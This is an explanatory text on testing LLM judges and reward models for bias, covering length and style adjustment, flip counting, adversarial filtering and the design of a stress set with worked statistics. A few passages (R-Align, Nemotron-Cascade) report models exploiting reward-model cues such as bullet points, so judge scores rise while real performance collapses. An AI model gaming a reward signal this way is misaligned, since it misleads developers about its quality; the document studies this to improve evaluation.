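In 2024, several small judges seemed to match GPT-4 because their developers had tested them on data similar to their training data. Huang, Qu and colleagues also tested them on other data in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024). The table gives scores in percent for three of the judges. Each judge has a different test set of its own, so its score on that set is comparable only with GPT-4's in the same row.

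| Judge | Own test set | GPT-4 on that set | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 84.2 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| PandaLM 7B | 69.0 | 75.8 | 59.0 | 26.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 53.6 | 56.9 | 70.0 | 28.3 |

GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the natural pairs and 73.1% on the adversarial ones, again with the four adversarial groups weighted equally. The small judges scored far lower on both, so misleading cues were not their only problem. On MT-Bench, an ordinary set from a different source, they scored 49% to 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4. MT-Bench alone would have been enough to show that these judges were no substitute for GPT-4.

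The adversarial scores, unlike the other tests, show that these judges usually preferred the worse answer. They scored 27% to 31%, whereas a judge that only failed to understand the new data would score near 50%. PandaLM had an extra disadvantage because it learned from verdicts by GPT-3.5, the model that Zeng and colleagues used to select difficult pairs.

Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, as a classifier on the same kind of data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, about a point below JudgeLM itself, but averaged 39.9% on the adversarial pairs. This supports their suspicion that a judge can do well on these in-house tests by learning surface patterns.

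### When the ranking of methods reverses

The choice between pairwise comparison and single-answer grading can also depend on the test data. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs. For single-answer grading, they scored the two answers separately and compared the scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

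| Judge | MT-Bench, pairwise | MT-Bench, single-answer | LLMBar, pairwise | LLMBar, single-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 51.6 | 36.1 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.2 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 67.9 | 54.6 | 77.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 52.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 |

Pairwise comparison did better than single-answer grading on MT-Bench for every judge, but single-answer grading did better on LLMBar. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers side by side gives the judge useful context but also draws its attention to superficial differences. In 64 of 100 pairwise comparisons where the judge chose the worse answer, its explanation had correctly described that answer's weaknesses.

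The reversal is less certain than it looks because the scoring also differed. On MT-Bench, which allows ties, Jeong and colleagues used the judge's scores directly, so two answers with the same score counted as a tie even when people preferred one of them. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives finer scores and far fewer ties. Single-answer grading may therefore have done worse on MT-Bench partly because its scores were coarse. On LLMBar, GPT-4o did only 1.9 points better with single-answer grading, a difference of about six pairs, so there is little evidence of a real difference for that model.

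Jeong and colleagues also tried a mixed method, in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's pairwise accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often misleading pairs occur in the developer's own data.

### Adjusting ordinary judgments with statistics

Developers can also check whether a cue influences ordinary judgments without building new pairs. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard from 2023, gives each model 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then compares the model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The win rates favoured models that wrote long answers, so Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

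They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the baseline fixed, it has this form:

P(model's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψ × γ)

Here σ is again the logistic function, and θ is the model's general strength. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. Because tanh levels off, the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. The last term allows for the difficulty γ of each instruction, with ψ measuring how much that difficulty affects the model. To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to 0 and averaged the predicted probability over all the instructions.

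The length adjustment was tested by asking the same models for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining difference may be partly legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote much shorter answers than the baseline, rose 20 places on the adjusted leaderboard.

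The adjusted ranking was also closer to the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Human voters have style preferences too, so a closer match with their votes doesn't prove that the judge's bias is gone.

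Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses a similar adjustment for those human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (first published by LMSYS in 2024 as *Does style matter?*). They added four features to the ranking model: the differences between two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. They divided each length difference by the combined length of the answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

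### Why a correlation cannot establish a bias

In the example of 1,000 pairs, Judge A has no length bias, yet it picks the longer answer 710 times, 680 times correctly and 30 times by mistake in the conflict pairs. A perfect judge would pick the longer answer 800 times, and Judge B picks it 870 times. A regression on the verdicts alone would find a preference for length in all three judges. It couldn't show that only Judge B is biased, because the verdicts don't distinguish bias from legitimate preference.

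Adjusting for length could remove credit for real quality. Li and colleagues give the example of reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. They describe their analysis as observational and say that randomised trials are needed to measure the effect of style.

Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an extension from April 2025, added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each answer. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask for harsh answers, with requests such as "Roast me". For those users, a negative tone is part of doing the task well.

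Adjustment is still useful as an easy first check. It covers the answers that people receive in practice, and a ranking that changes a lot when length is held equal deserves closer inspection. But it accounts only for features that someone has measured, and it can't replace controlled edits as evidence that a feature causes a judge's preference.

### Whether the scores predict results in use

RewardBench 2 tested whether its scores predict how well a reward model selects answers and how well it works for training other models. In the selection test, a model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. Average RewardBench 2 scores predicted the quality of these selections well, with a correlation of 0.87.

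The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to training. The team used 17 different reward models to train a model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Very low benchmark scores went with poorer results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the model being trained. When a reward model came from a different line of models than the one being trained, training often failed to help, even if the reward model had a top score. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

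Earlier results were worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with those models. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

Work from 2026 has somewhat improved predictions of training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and a few help. Measures that account for these differences usually predicted training results better, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with selection and 0.37 with PPO training for its own benchmark, compared with 0.14 or less for two alternatives. These values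 are consistent with a test of only six reward models, and with so few models, none of the correlations would be distinguishable from zero.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B in two runs, one with Qwen3 14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. Both judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The judge's scores kept rising in both runs, but the model's performance on separate tests improved with Qwen3 14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

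The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it uses bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3 14B for 40%. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to exploit cues like bullet points during training.

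A proposed stricter score counts a verdict only if the reasons are also sound. The reported correlations between each score and training results appear to cover seven judges, including RRM-32B. The last two rows of the table leave out RRM-32B and use the published scores of the other six.

| Score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, as reported | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
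| Verdict and reasons, as reported | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Verdict only, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The very low correlations for ordinary accuracy therefore come mostly from one judge. Among the other six, ordinary accuracy predicted the results fairly well, and the stricter score did somewhat better. The stricter score's main advantage was identifying the judge that failed, which is valuable, but one failure is weak evidence that it can do this in general. In addition, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the matches, and a judge's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict.

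There is even less evidence on whether stress scores predict training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that how easily the trained model could exploit a reward model mattered more than the reward model's RewardBench score, which suggests that a good measure of bias should help predict training results. The closest thing to a direct test is RewardBench 2's Focus domain, whose misleading answers follow LLMBar's method. Focus scores correlated less well with selection results than scores in most other domains did, but *RewardBench 2* notes that the seven benchmarks behind those results didn't test the skill Focus measures.

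A more direct experiment would be to train copies of the same model, each with a different judge, using judges that have similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data but differ in their sensitivity to bias. Skywork-Reward-V2 and the RewardBench 2 team's model would be a natural first pair.

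## How a stress test can give the wrong answer

Choosing judges by how sensitive they are to a cue only makes sense if the stress test measured that sensitivity correctly. A mistake in the counting, the edits or the choice of items can make an unbiased judge look biased, or hide a bias completely.

### Counting flips in one direction only

The bias sensitivity rate doesn't count wrong verdicts that become right after an edit. Zhou and colleagues also published that count for JudgeBiasBench's 4,504 items. The last column below shows the right verdicts that became wrong minus the wrong verdicts that became right.

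| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias sensitivity rate | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 444 | 222 | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 476 | 273 | 12.3% | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 437 | 340 | 12.4% | 2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 2.1 points |

Kimi K2 has a slightly higher sensitivity rate than DeepSeek-R1 but less than half the net loss. A developer who read only the sensitivity rate would miss the difference in net loss.

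McNemar's test checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. A judge that varies at random between two versions of a pair is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so noise alone should produce similar counts. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Noise alone would push the statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is (93 − 1)² / 675, or 12.5, for Claude and 778 for GPT-3.5. Both judges therefore got worse after the edits, although Claude's drop was a tenth the size of GPT-3.5's.

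The test can miss a shift that is too small to flip many verdicts. Skywork-Reward-V2's losses and gains nearly cancelled out, but the average gap between its scores for the better and the worse answer shrank by 7%, from 9.15 to 8.54. The gap shrank by 36% for the RewardBench 2 team's model. The average gap reflects every pair, including those where the verdict stayed the same.

Surprisingly, 40% of Claude's 727 wrong verdicts on the original items became right after edits meant to mislead it, compared with 8% of GPT-3.5's. Noise on close pairs explains some of this. The filter probably explains some too, because it selected edited pairs that another strong judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got right. Claude's net loss may therefore understate the harm done by the cues.

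Repeated runs and harmless edits provide a baseline for both counts. Suppose a judge is right on 850 of 1,000 unedited pairs and then judges three more versions of each pair.

| Second version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias sensitivity rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pair again | 30 | 30 | 3.5% | 0 points |
| Harmless rewording | 50 | 40 | 5.9% | 1 point |
| Misleading cue | 110 | 30 | 12.9% | 8 points |

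Nearly half of the 12.9% would have appeared without any misleading cue, but the cue accounts for about 7 of the 8 points of net loss. For a fair comparison, the same model should write both kinds of edit and change about the same amount of text. JudgeBiasBench has neither baseline.

### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit that adds the cue can also make the answer better or worse. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the cue of concrete detail with a wrong answer that says 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The edited version says 0.110 is "0.20 greater" than 0.90, which is a second mistake. This gives a careful judge another reason to reject the answer, so the test would understate the judge's bias.

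In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check their edits more thoroughly than most researchers do. They made seven kinds of edit to 4,500 answers, with one version of each edit meant to raise the judge's score and another meant to lower it. One answer explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. The formal version describes moss and trees as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". Besides making the tone formal, this adds technical terms and an error, since taxonomy classifies organisms, not their habitats.

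Two of the seven kinds of edit, length and tone, reword the answer itself. For each of these, six graduate students compared 250 pairs of original and edited answers, with three students rating each pair. They rated the edited answer on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, from 1 (much worse than the original) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better). The averages ranged from 2.94 to 3.02. For overall quality, 6.3% of ratings for the length edits and 5.2% for the tone edits were below 3.

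An ordinary significance test can't show that two versions are equally good, because it may miss a real difference when the sample is small. Xu and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which has to rule out averages below 2.7 and above 3.3, and every average passed.

The margin of 0.3 is fairly generous. The students' scale spans four points and the judge's, from 1 to 10, spans nine, so 0.3 on the students' scale corresponds to about 0.7 on the judge's. Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores for shortened answers by 0.6, which a quality loss within the margin could explain. The ratings themselves are more reassuring than the test, since even the lowest average is unlikely to be below about 2.87. But the published averages combine lengthened and shortened answers, so a gain for one could hide a loss for the other.

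The other edits add to the original text without changing its wording. For example, one adds a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. A judge could reasonably treat such a note as evidence. To test this, Xu and colleagues had students rate 250 pairs for each of four kinds of added material, and the average ratings were between 2.96 and 3.04. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points when a note reported poor reviews. The researchers conclude that the judge overreacted.

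The comparison between the students and the judge isn't quite fair, because the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, while the judge scored one version at a time. The prompts printed in the paper have a slot for the answer but none for the question, although the paper's formal definition of a judge includes both. If the judge didn't see the question, it had even less to go on besides the note. A better test would show each version to different people, with exactly the text the judge received.

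Checkers may also tend to go along with a label they have seen. The two students who checked JudgeBiasBench saw the original pair and its label before deciding whether the same answer was still better. *UNMASK*, an automated search for shortcuts in labelled data, hid the expected label from the model that checked its edits. A person reviewed 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label. Five of the six failures were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely".

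### Filters that share the bias

A model that filters out faulty edits may share the judge's bias. It will then reject the pairs most likely to reveal that bias, as may have happened with JudgeBiasBench's race pairs.

High agreement with a second model does not by itself show that a filter works. For their training data, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write misleading answers and then check them, and it rejected 11.9%. A much larger Qwen model repeated the check and agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of the items. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4o was not simply approving its own work. But a checker that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-4o on 88.1% of the items, assuming the rejection and agreement rates both cover the full set. It would be more useful to know how many items both models rejected.

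A quality filter also does not confirm that the intended cue is present. People checked 100 of the training items that GPT-4o had approved and found that the better answer was still better in 96% of them, but the intended cue was present in only 87%. When the cue was concrete detail, it was present in 10 of 14 items. A missing cue makes a judge look unbiased, so people need to check for the cue as well as for quality.

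### Designs that can only show one direction

JudgeBiasBench's position test puts the better answer first and then moves it to second place. The bias sensitivity rate measures only the correct verdicts that a judge loses after the swap, so it can detect a preference for the first answer but misses a preference for the second, which adds correct verdicts. For example, a judge might recognise the better answer in half of the pairs and choose the second answer in the rest. It would be right on 50% of the original pairs and 100% of the swapped pairs, so its sensitivity rate would be zero despite a severe position bias.

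The "wait, let me think" test has the same fixed order, so a judge that strongly prefers the first answer will tend to stay with the right one regardless of the phrase. Position bias, rather than resistance to the phrase, may explain why GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 8B, which had the highest rates in the position test, each had their lowest rate in this one.

The accuracy figures on unedited pairs support this explanation. GPT-3.5 was right on 83% of these pairs in both of these tests but on only 57% in the test with a claimed majority, which draws on the same collection and is also unfiltered. Qwen3 8B's accuracy was also about 20 points lower in the majority test. Kimi K2 had no such gap, scoring 68% and 76% in the two tests and 72% in the majority test, but it still lost a quarter of its correct verdicts in the position test. It may be inconsistent on close pairs without strongly preferring the first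 position.

Testers can fix this by starting with the better answer first in half of the pairs and second in the other half, and by reporting both kinds of flip. The same applies to other cues. JudgeBiasBench attaches its statements about gender and race only to the better answer, so its sensitivity rate can't reveal a judge that unfairly rewards those statements.

An edit meant to raise a judge's score can lower it. When a note claimed that most reviewers had liked an answer, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average score of 5.38, down from 5.84 without the note. Xu and colleagues report this, but their summary of the supposedly favourable edits averages only the five kinds that raised scores. For Llama, those five raised the score by 0.23 points on average, while the average across all seven was only 0.07. Including the other two would have strengthened their main finding that judges penalise unfavourable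 cues more than they reward favourable ones.

### Filtering against one model

*SWAG* (2018) used an early version of adversarial filtering. It trained a model on part of a dataset, found the wrong answers in the rest that the model easily recognised as wrong, replaced them with ones that fooled it, and repeated this several times. The resulting test is difficult, but most difficult for the model that did the filtering.

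Suppose judges A and B are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 200 pairs that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them and B scores about 80%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. If half of B's mistakes were instead on those same 200 pairs, B would score 50%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, oppose adversarial filtering mainly because a model can reach the top of a filtered benchmark by making different mistakes from the filtering model, without making fewer. They add that filtering can remove all the items that test a skill the filtering model has mastered. For instance, a set filtered against a judge with no position bias might contain almost no items that reveal position bias in another judge.

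Experiments in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) support the first objection. The paper filtered several language tests against different models. Stronger filtering models made the tests harder for every model, and models built on the same pretrained model as the filter could lose places in the ranking. On two tests with three possible labels, the scores bunched between 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the ranking.

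Using a panel of models instead of one reduces the problem but does not remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why with the example of a four-model panel that keeps a question if fewer than two models answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three models is right, model A's answer decides, and the question stays only if A is wrong.

Li found that this disadvantage persisted on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, when panel members answered in a different prompt format. A panel drawn half from one line of models also put that line's other models at a modest disadvantage. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from an older test, unusual changes in ranking mostly affected models scoring near chance and descendants of Llama 2, whose line had half of the panel's votes. Li found no clear reversal between the filtering models and unrelated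 ones.

*Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform where people write examples to fool current models, answers several of these objections. It recommends using several model architectures, keeping the examples from earlier rounds, and also testing on ordinary data, so that the results cover both the average and the worst case. It concedes that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, but suggests that a varied group of good models may be a reasonable stand-in.

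Filtering a dataset against only one model may not remove the cues that give answers away to other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still picked the right option 51.5% of the time without seeing the question, so the remaining items still contained cues it could use.

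Bowman and Dahl agree with the main reason for filtering, that easy items provide little information about strong models. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They also suggest that researchers could use adversarial examples more fairly by comparing how hard it is to find failures in each of several systems.

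For LLM judges, the criticism applies mainly to comparisons. Developers can sensibly filter items against their own judge to collect its failures, but they can't compare its low score on those items with another judge's score. JudgeBench-Pro was filtered with Qwen3 32B, so its scores for other Qwen judges are probably a little too low. Testing the judges on a random sample of the unfiltered items would show how much of any gap between them the filter created.

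### Shortcuts in the test set

A judge can also do well on a stress set for the wrong reason. If the worse answer is always the longer one, always choosing the shorter answer earns a perfect score, so a judge biased toward short answers will look unbiased.

*UNMASK* found patterns of this kind in RewardBench 2. A language model proposed surface features without seeing the labels and wrote each one as a line of code, such as a test for more than 300 words. Ravuru and Srivastava then checked which features correlated with good or bad answers and repeated the check on separate data.

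In the Focus domain, where three answers in four are bad, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were bad. The odds of being bad were 6.39 times as high for these answers as for shorter ones, which implies that about 58% of the shorter answers were good. A judge could therefore do much better than guessing just by choosing a short answer. Having more than three bullet points was almost as strong a sign of a bad answer. These patterns result from how Focus was built, since its misleading answers follow LLMBar's method and are often the more elaborate ones.

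Other domains have different patterns:

| Domain | Feature | Goes with | Share of answers with the feature that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Good answers | 89% |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Good answers | 86% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Good answers | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the question | Bad answers | 84% |

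The 47% for headings is also well above chance, because only a quarter of the answers in that domain are good. In the precise-instructions domain, none of the 95 candidate features passed, but the method could have missed patterns that are hard to express in code.

Some of these features may be part of what makes an answer good. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right response, and refusals tend to contain apologies. In Ties, mentioning the Hogwarts houses from *Harry Potter* was associated with good answers, presumably because a question asked for one.

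Finding a pattern in the data also doesn't show that a judge uses it. The researchers tested no judge on RewardBench 2, and in their experiments on other datasets, some patterns had no clear effect on a model's predictions. In a dataset of sentence pairs, they found ten patterns and removed each one from examples without changing the correct label. This affected the predictions of BERT, an older language model, for nine patterns, and of RoBERTa, a related model, for six. In two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns they tested this way had a clear effect.

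A developer can check a stress set by scoring a simple rule on it, such as "choose the shorter answer" or "choose the answer that apologises", and by running the judge with the question hidden, as in the legal test. If either does nearly as well as the judge with the full prompt, the set is a poor test of whether the judge recognises quality.

### Calling a judgment error a bias

CALM's list of biases includes "fallacy oversight", a failure to notice faulty reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is a judgment error rather than a bias. In an example about the square root of 36, there is no irrelevant cue that a researcher could remove to correct the verdict.

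They make the same objection to "familiar knowledge" bias, one of the six types in EvalBiasBench. In their example, a user asks about the sentence "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The correct answer explains that the person did nothing to ease the awkwardness. The wrong answer says that the person tried to make everyone more comfortable, which is what "breaking the ice" would mean. A judge that prefers the wrong answer has misunderstood the sentence.

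The second case is less clear-cut, because a judge might accept the wrong answer because it resembles a well-known idiom, not because it misunderstands the sentence. Adding a third answer that is just as wrong but unrelated to the idiom, such as one in which the person left some ice on a table, could help to separate these explanations. If the judge accepts both wrong answers about equally often, it probably doesn't understand the sentence. If it accepts the familiar one much more often, and people rate both as equally wrong and equally well written, the judge is using familiarity as a cue.

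## What to put in a stress set and how to use it beside held-out data

A judge can get a stress item wrong because of the cue, a gap in its knowledge, chance or a faulty edit. A developer needs several versions of the same item to tell these causes apart. Suppose a company is building a stress set for a judge that reads a factual question and two answers and picks the more accurate one.

### Choosing the cues

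The company has 2,000 labelled pairs from ordinary use. It sets 1,000 aside to estimate the judge's accuracy and searches the other 1,000 for cues. The two halves need to stay separate because anyone who reads the judge's mistakes will adjust the prompt to fix them, which will make the judge's score on those pairs too high.

The judge gets 120 of the search pairs wrong. A feature may be common among these mistakes because it is common everywhere, so the developer also reads 120 pairs that the judge got right. The table counts the pairs in which only the worse answer has the feature.

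| Feature of the worse answer | 120 wrong verdicts | 120 right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 41 | 14 |
| At least twice as long | 35 | 15 |
| Assertive wording | 30 | 13 |
| Headings or bullet points | 26 | 24 |

Citations, long answers and assertive wording are more than twice as common among the mistakes, so they are suspected cues. The counts don't prove that any of them influenced the judge, since answers to hard questions may contain more citations anyway. Mistakes without any suspected cue are probably judgment errors.

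Published results can suggest cues to test that are too rare to stand out in 120 mistakes. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 500 test items for each of three cues. Llama 3.3 70B added the cue to the wrong answer and made the correct one plainer or more hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 99.0% of the items with assertive wording, 97.6% of those with polished formatting and 78.8% of those with invented citations. Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 92.8%, 91.2% and 51.0%, in the same order.

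Yin and colleagues give no scores for the unedited answers, so some of these errors may come from missing knowledge. But the items on citations and assertive wording use the same collection of questions, so missing knowledge can hardly explain the 42-point gap between them. The company should test citations. It also keeps formatting as a fourth cue, because earlier studies found that formatting strongly affected other judges.

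### Writing the versions of one item

One of the questions is when the Suez Canal opened. The correct answer is 1869, and a plausible mistake is 1859, the year construction began. The table shows the versions for assertive wording.

| Version | Answer X | Answer Y | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It opened in 1869, after ten years of construction. | It opened in 1859. Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project. | X |
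| Cue on the worse answer | Unchanged | There is no doubt that it opened in 1859. Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project. | X |
| Cue on the better answer | There is no doubt that it opened in 1869, after ten years of construction. | Unchanged | X |
| Harmless edit | Unchanged | The year in which it opened was 1859. Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project. | X |
| Real quality change | It opened in 1859, after ten years of construction. | It opened in 1869. Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project. | Y |

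The judge reads each version once in each order, except the original, which it reads twice in each order, for a total of 12 verdicts. The harmless edit adds about as many words as the cue, so it can serve as a baseline. If the judge still picks X after the dates are swapped, it is not responding to the dates.

The version with the cue on the better answer shows the direction of a bias. The next table shows how three hypothetical judges might do on 400 questions. A judge gets credit for a question only if it is right with the answers in both orders.

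| Version | Judge drawn to assertive wording | Judge that penalises it | Judge that it distracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Harmless edit | 336 | 336 | 336 |
| Cue on the worse answer | 300 | 350 | 310 |
| Cue on the better answer | 350 | 300 | 310 |

If assertive wording appeared only in the worse answers in a stress set, a judge that penalises it would score best. In use, that judge would reject correct answers for sounding confident.

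Citations need more care because the developer can add a real, relevant source to the correct answer, but any source cited for the wrong answer, 1859, must be invented or misrepresented. The test may therefore understate the judge's bias toward citations.

With four cues, each question needs 30 verdicts, because all four share the original, its repeat and the real quality change. So 400 questions need 12,000 verdicts, or 6,000 comparisons, each judged in both orders. Soumik puts the cost of such a comparison at about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, so the whole run would cost about $6 with Gemini or $90 with Claude.

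Human checking takes far longer. Each question has 13 edited versions, which makes 5,200 to check, and one person spending half a minute on each would need about 43 hours. Edits in which a program adds a fixed phrase, such as "There is no doubt that", need little checking. Rewrites by a language model need a closer look, and the checkers should not see the expected label.

### What to record

For each question, the developer should record the gold label, the evidence for it and the date someone last checked it, because some facts change. For each edited version, the developer should also record who or what made the edit and whether the checkers found the intended cue. The record should include the length of both answers, since an edit meant to change tone may also change length.

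The record of each verdict needs the question's identifier, the version, the order of the answers, the exact model, the prompt, the rubric and the settings, along with any scores or probabilities the judge gives.

### How many questions the set needs

Suppose the judge fails on 5 of 50 questions. The observed failure rate is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval estimates the range:

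(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Failures | Questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% to 7% |
| 5 | 50 | 4% to 21% |
| 20 | 200 | 7% to 15% |
| 40 | 400 | 7% to 13% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), would give an interval of 0% to 0% for no failures in 50. Checks of the edits are also subject to sampling uncertainty. Yin and colleagues read 50 edited examples for each cue and report no faults, which is compatible with faults in up to 7% of the items.

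To measure the effect of a cue, the developer compares two versions of the same questions. The judge drawn to assertive wording was right on 336 questions with the harmless edit and on 300 with the cue on the worse answer. Suppose that b = 50 questions went from right to wrong and c = 14 went from wrong to right. The net loss is 36 questions, or 9 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(64 − 36²/400) / 400 = 1.9 points

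The 95% interval for the loss therefore runs from about 5 to 13 points. With 50 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about −2 to 20, so the developer couldn't rule out that the cue had no effect. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect differences of about 4 to 5 points.

### Why more versions do not replace more questions

A developer might try to get 400 items by writing eight versions each of 50 questions. But a judge that doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened may fail on all eight versions of that question, and the last seven failures would add almost no information. The effective number of independent items is roughly

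n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of items, m is the number of versions per question, and ρ is the correlation between the results for versions of the same question. The table shows the effect when the judge fails on 10% of the 400 items.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of items | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 7% to 13% |
| 0.5 | 89 | 5% to 18% |
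| 1 | 50 | 4% to 21% |

The two orders of a pair are related in the same way. The simple solution is to count one result per question for each version, as in the table of three judges. For statistics that combine several versions, the developer can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples, but it must draw whole questions with all their versions. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a more general method that splits the variation in scores by source and uses the result to choose the number of items and raters.

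### Setting limits and reporting results

The company should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the judge, because it is easy to excuse a bad result afterwards. One rule could be that the whole 95% interval for the net loss must lie below 5 points for every cue. If noise alone flips 20 of 400 questions in each direction, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the judge passes only if its observed loss is below about 2 points. With 50 questions and the same flip rate, the margin would be about 9 points, and even a judge with no observed loss would fail. A judge used to train other models needs a stricter limit.

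Testing several cues also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests at the usual 5% level, an unbiased judge has a 19% chance of showing at least one significant change. The developer can require stronger evidence for each cue or repeat a doubtful test on new questions.

The report should give each cue its own result, with the interval and the number of questions, next to the held-out accuracy. Pooling the two produces a number that depends on how many stress items someone happened to write. Suppose a judge is right on 88% of 1,000 held-out pairs and 75% of 400 stress items. Its pooled accuracy is 84%. With 1,600 stress items and the same accuracy on each set, it would be 80%.

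### Keeping the set useful

The 400 questions used for the final decision should stay private. Developers also need a separate batch, perhaps 200 questions, to use while they adjust the prompt. The private questions should express each cue in different words from that batch, such as "It is beyond dispute that", so that a judge can't pass just because its prompt warns against one phrase.

All versions of a question belong in the same batch, and none of them should appear in the judge's training data. Otherwise, training on one version of the Suez question would give the judge the answer to the rest. Questions from public collections are riskier because the underlying model may have been trained on them.

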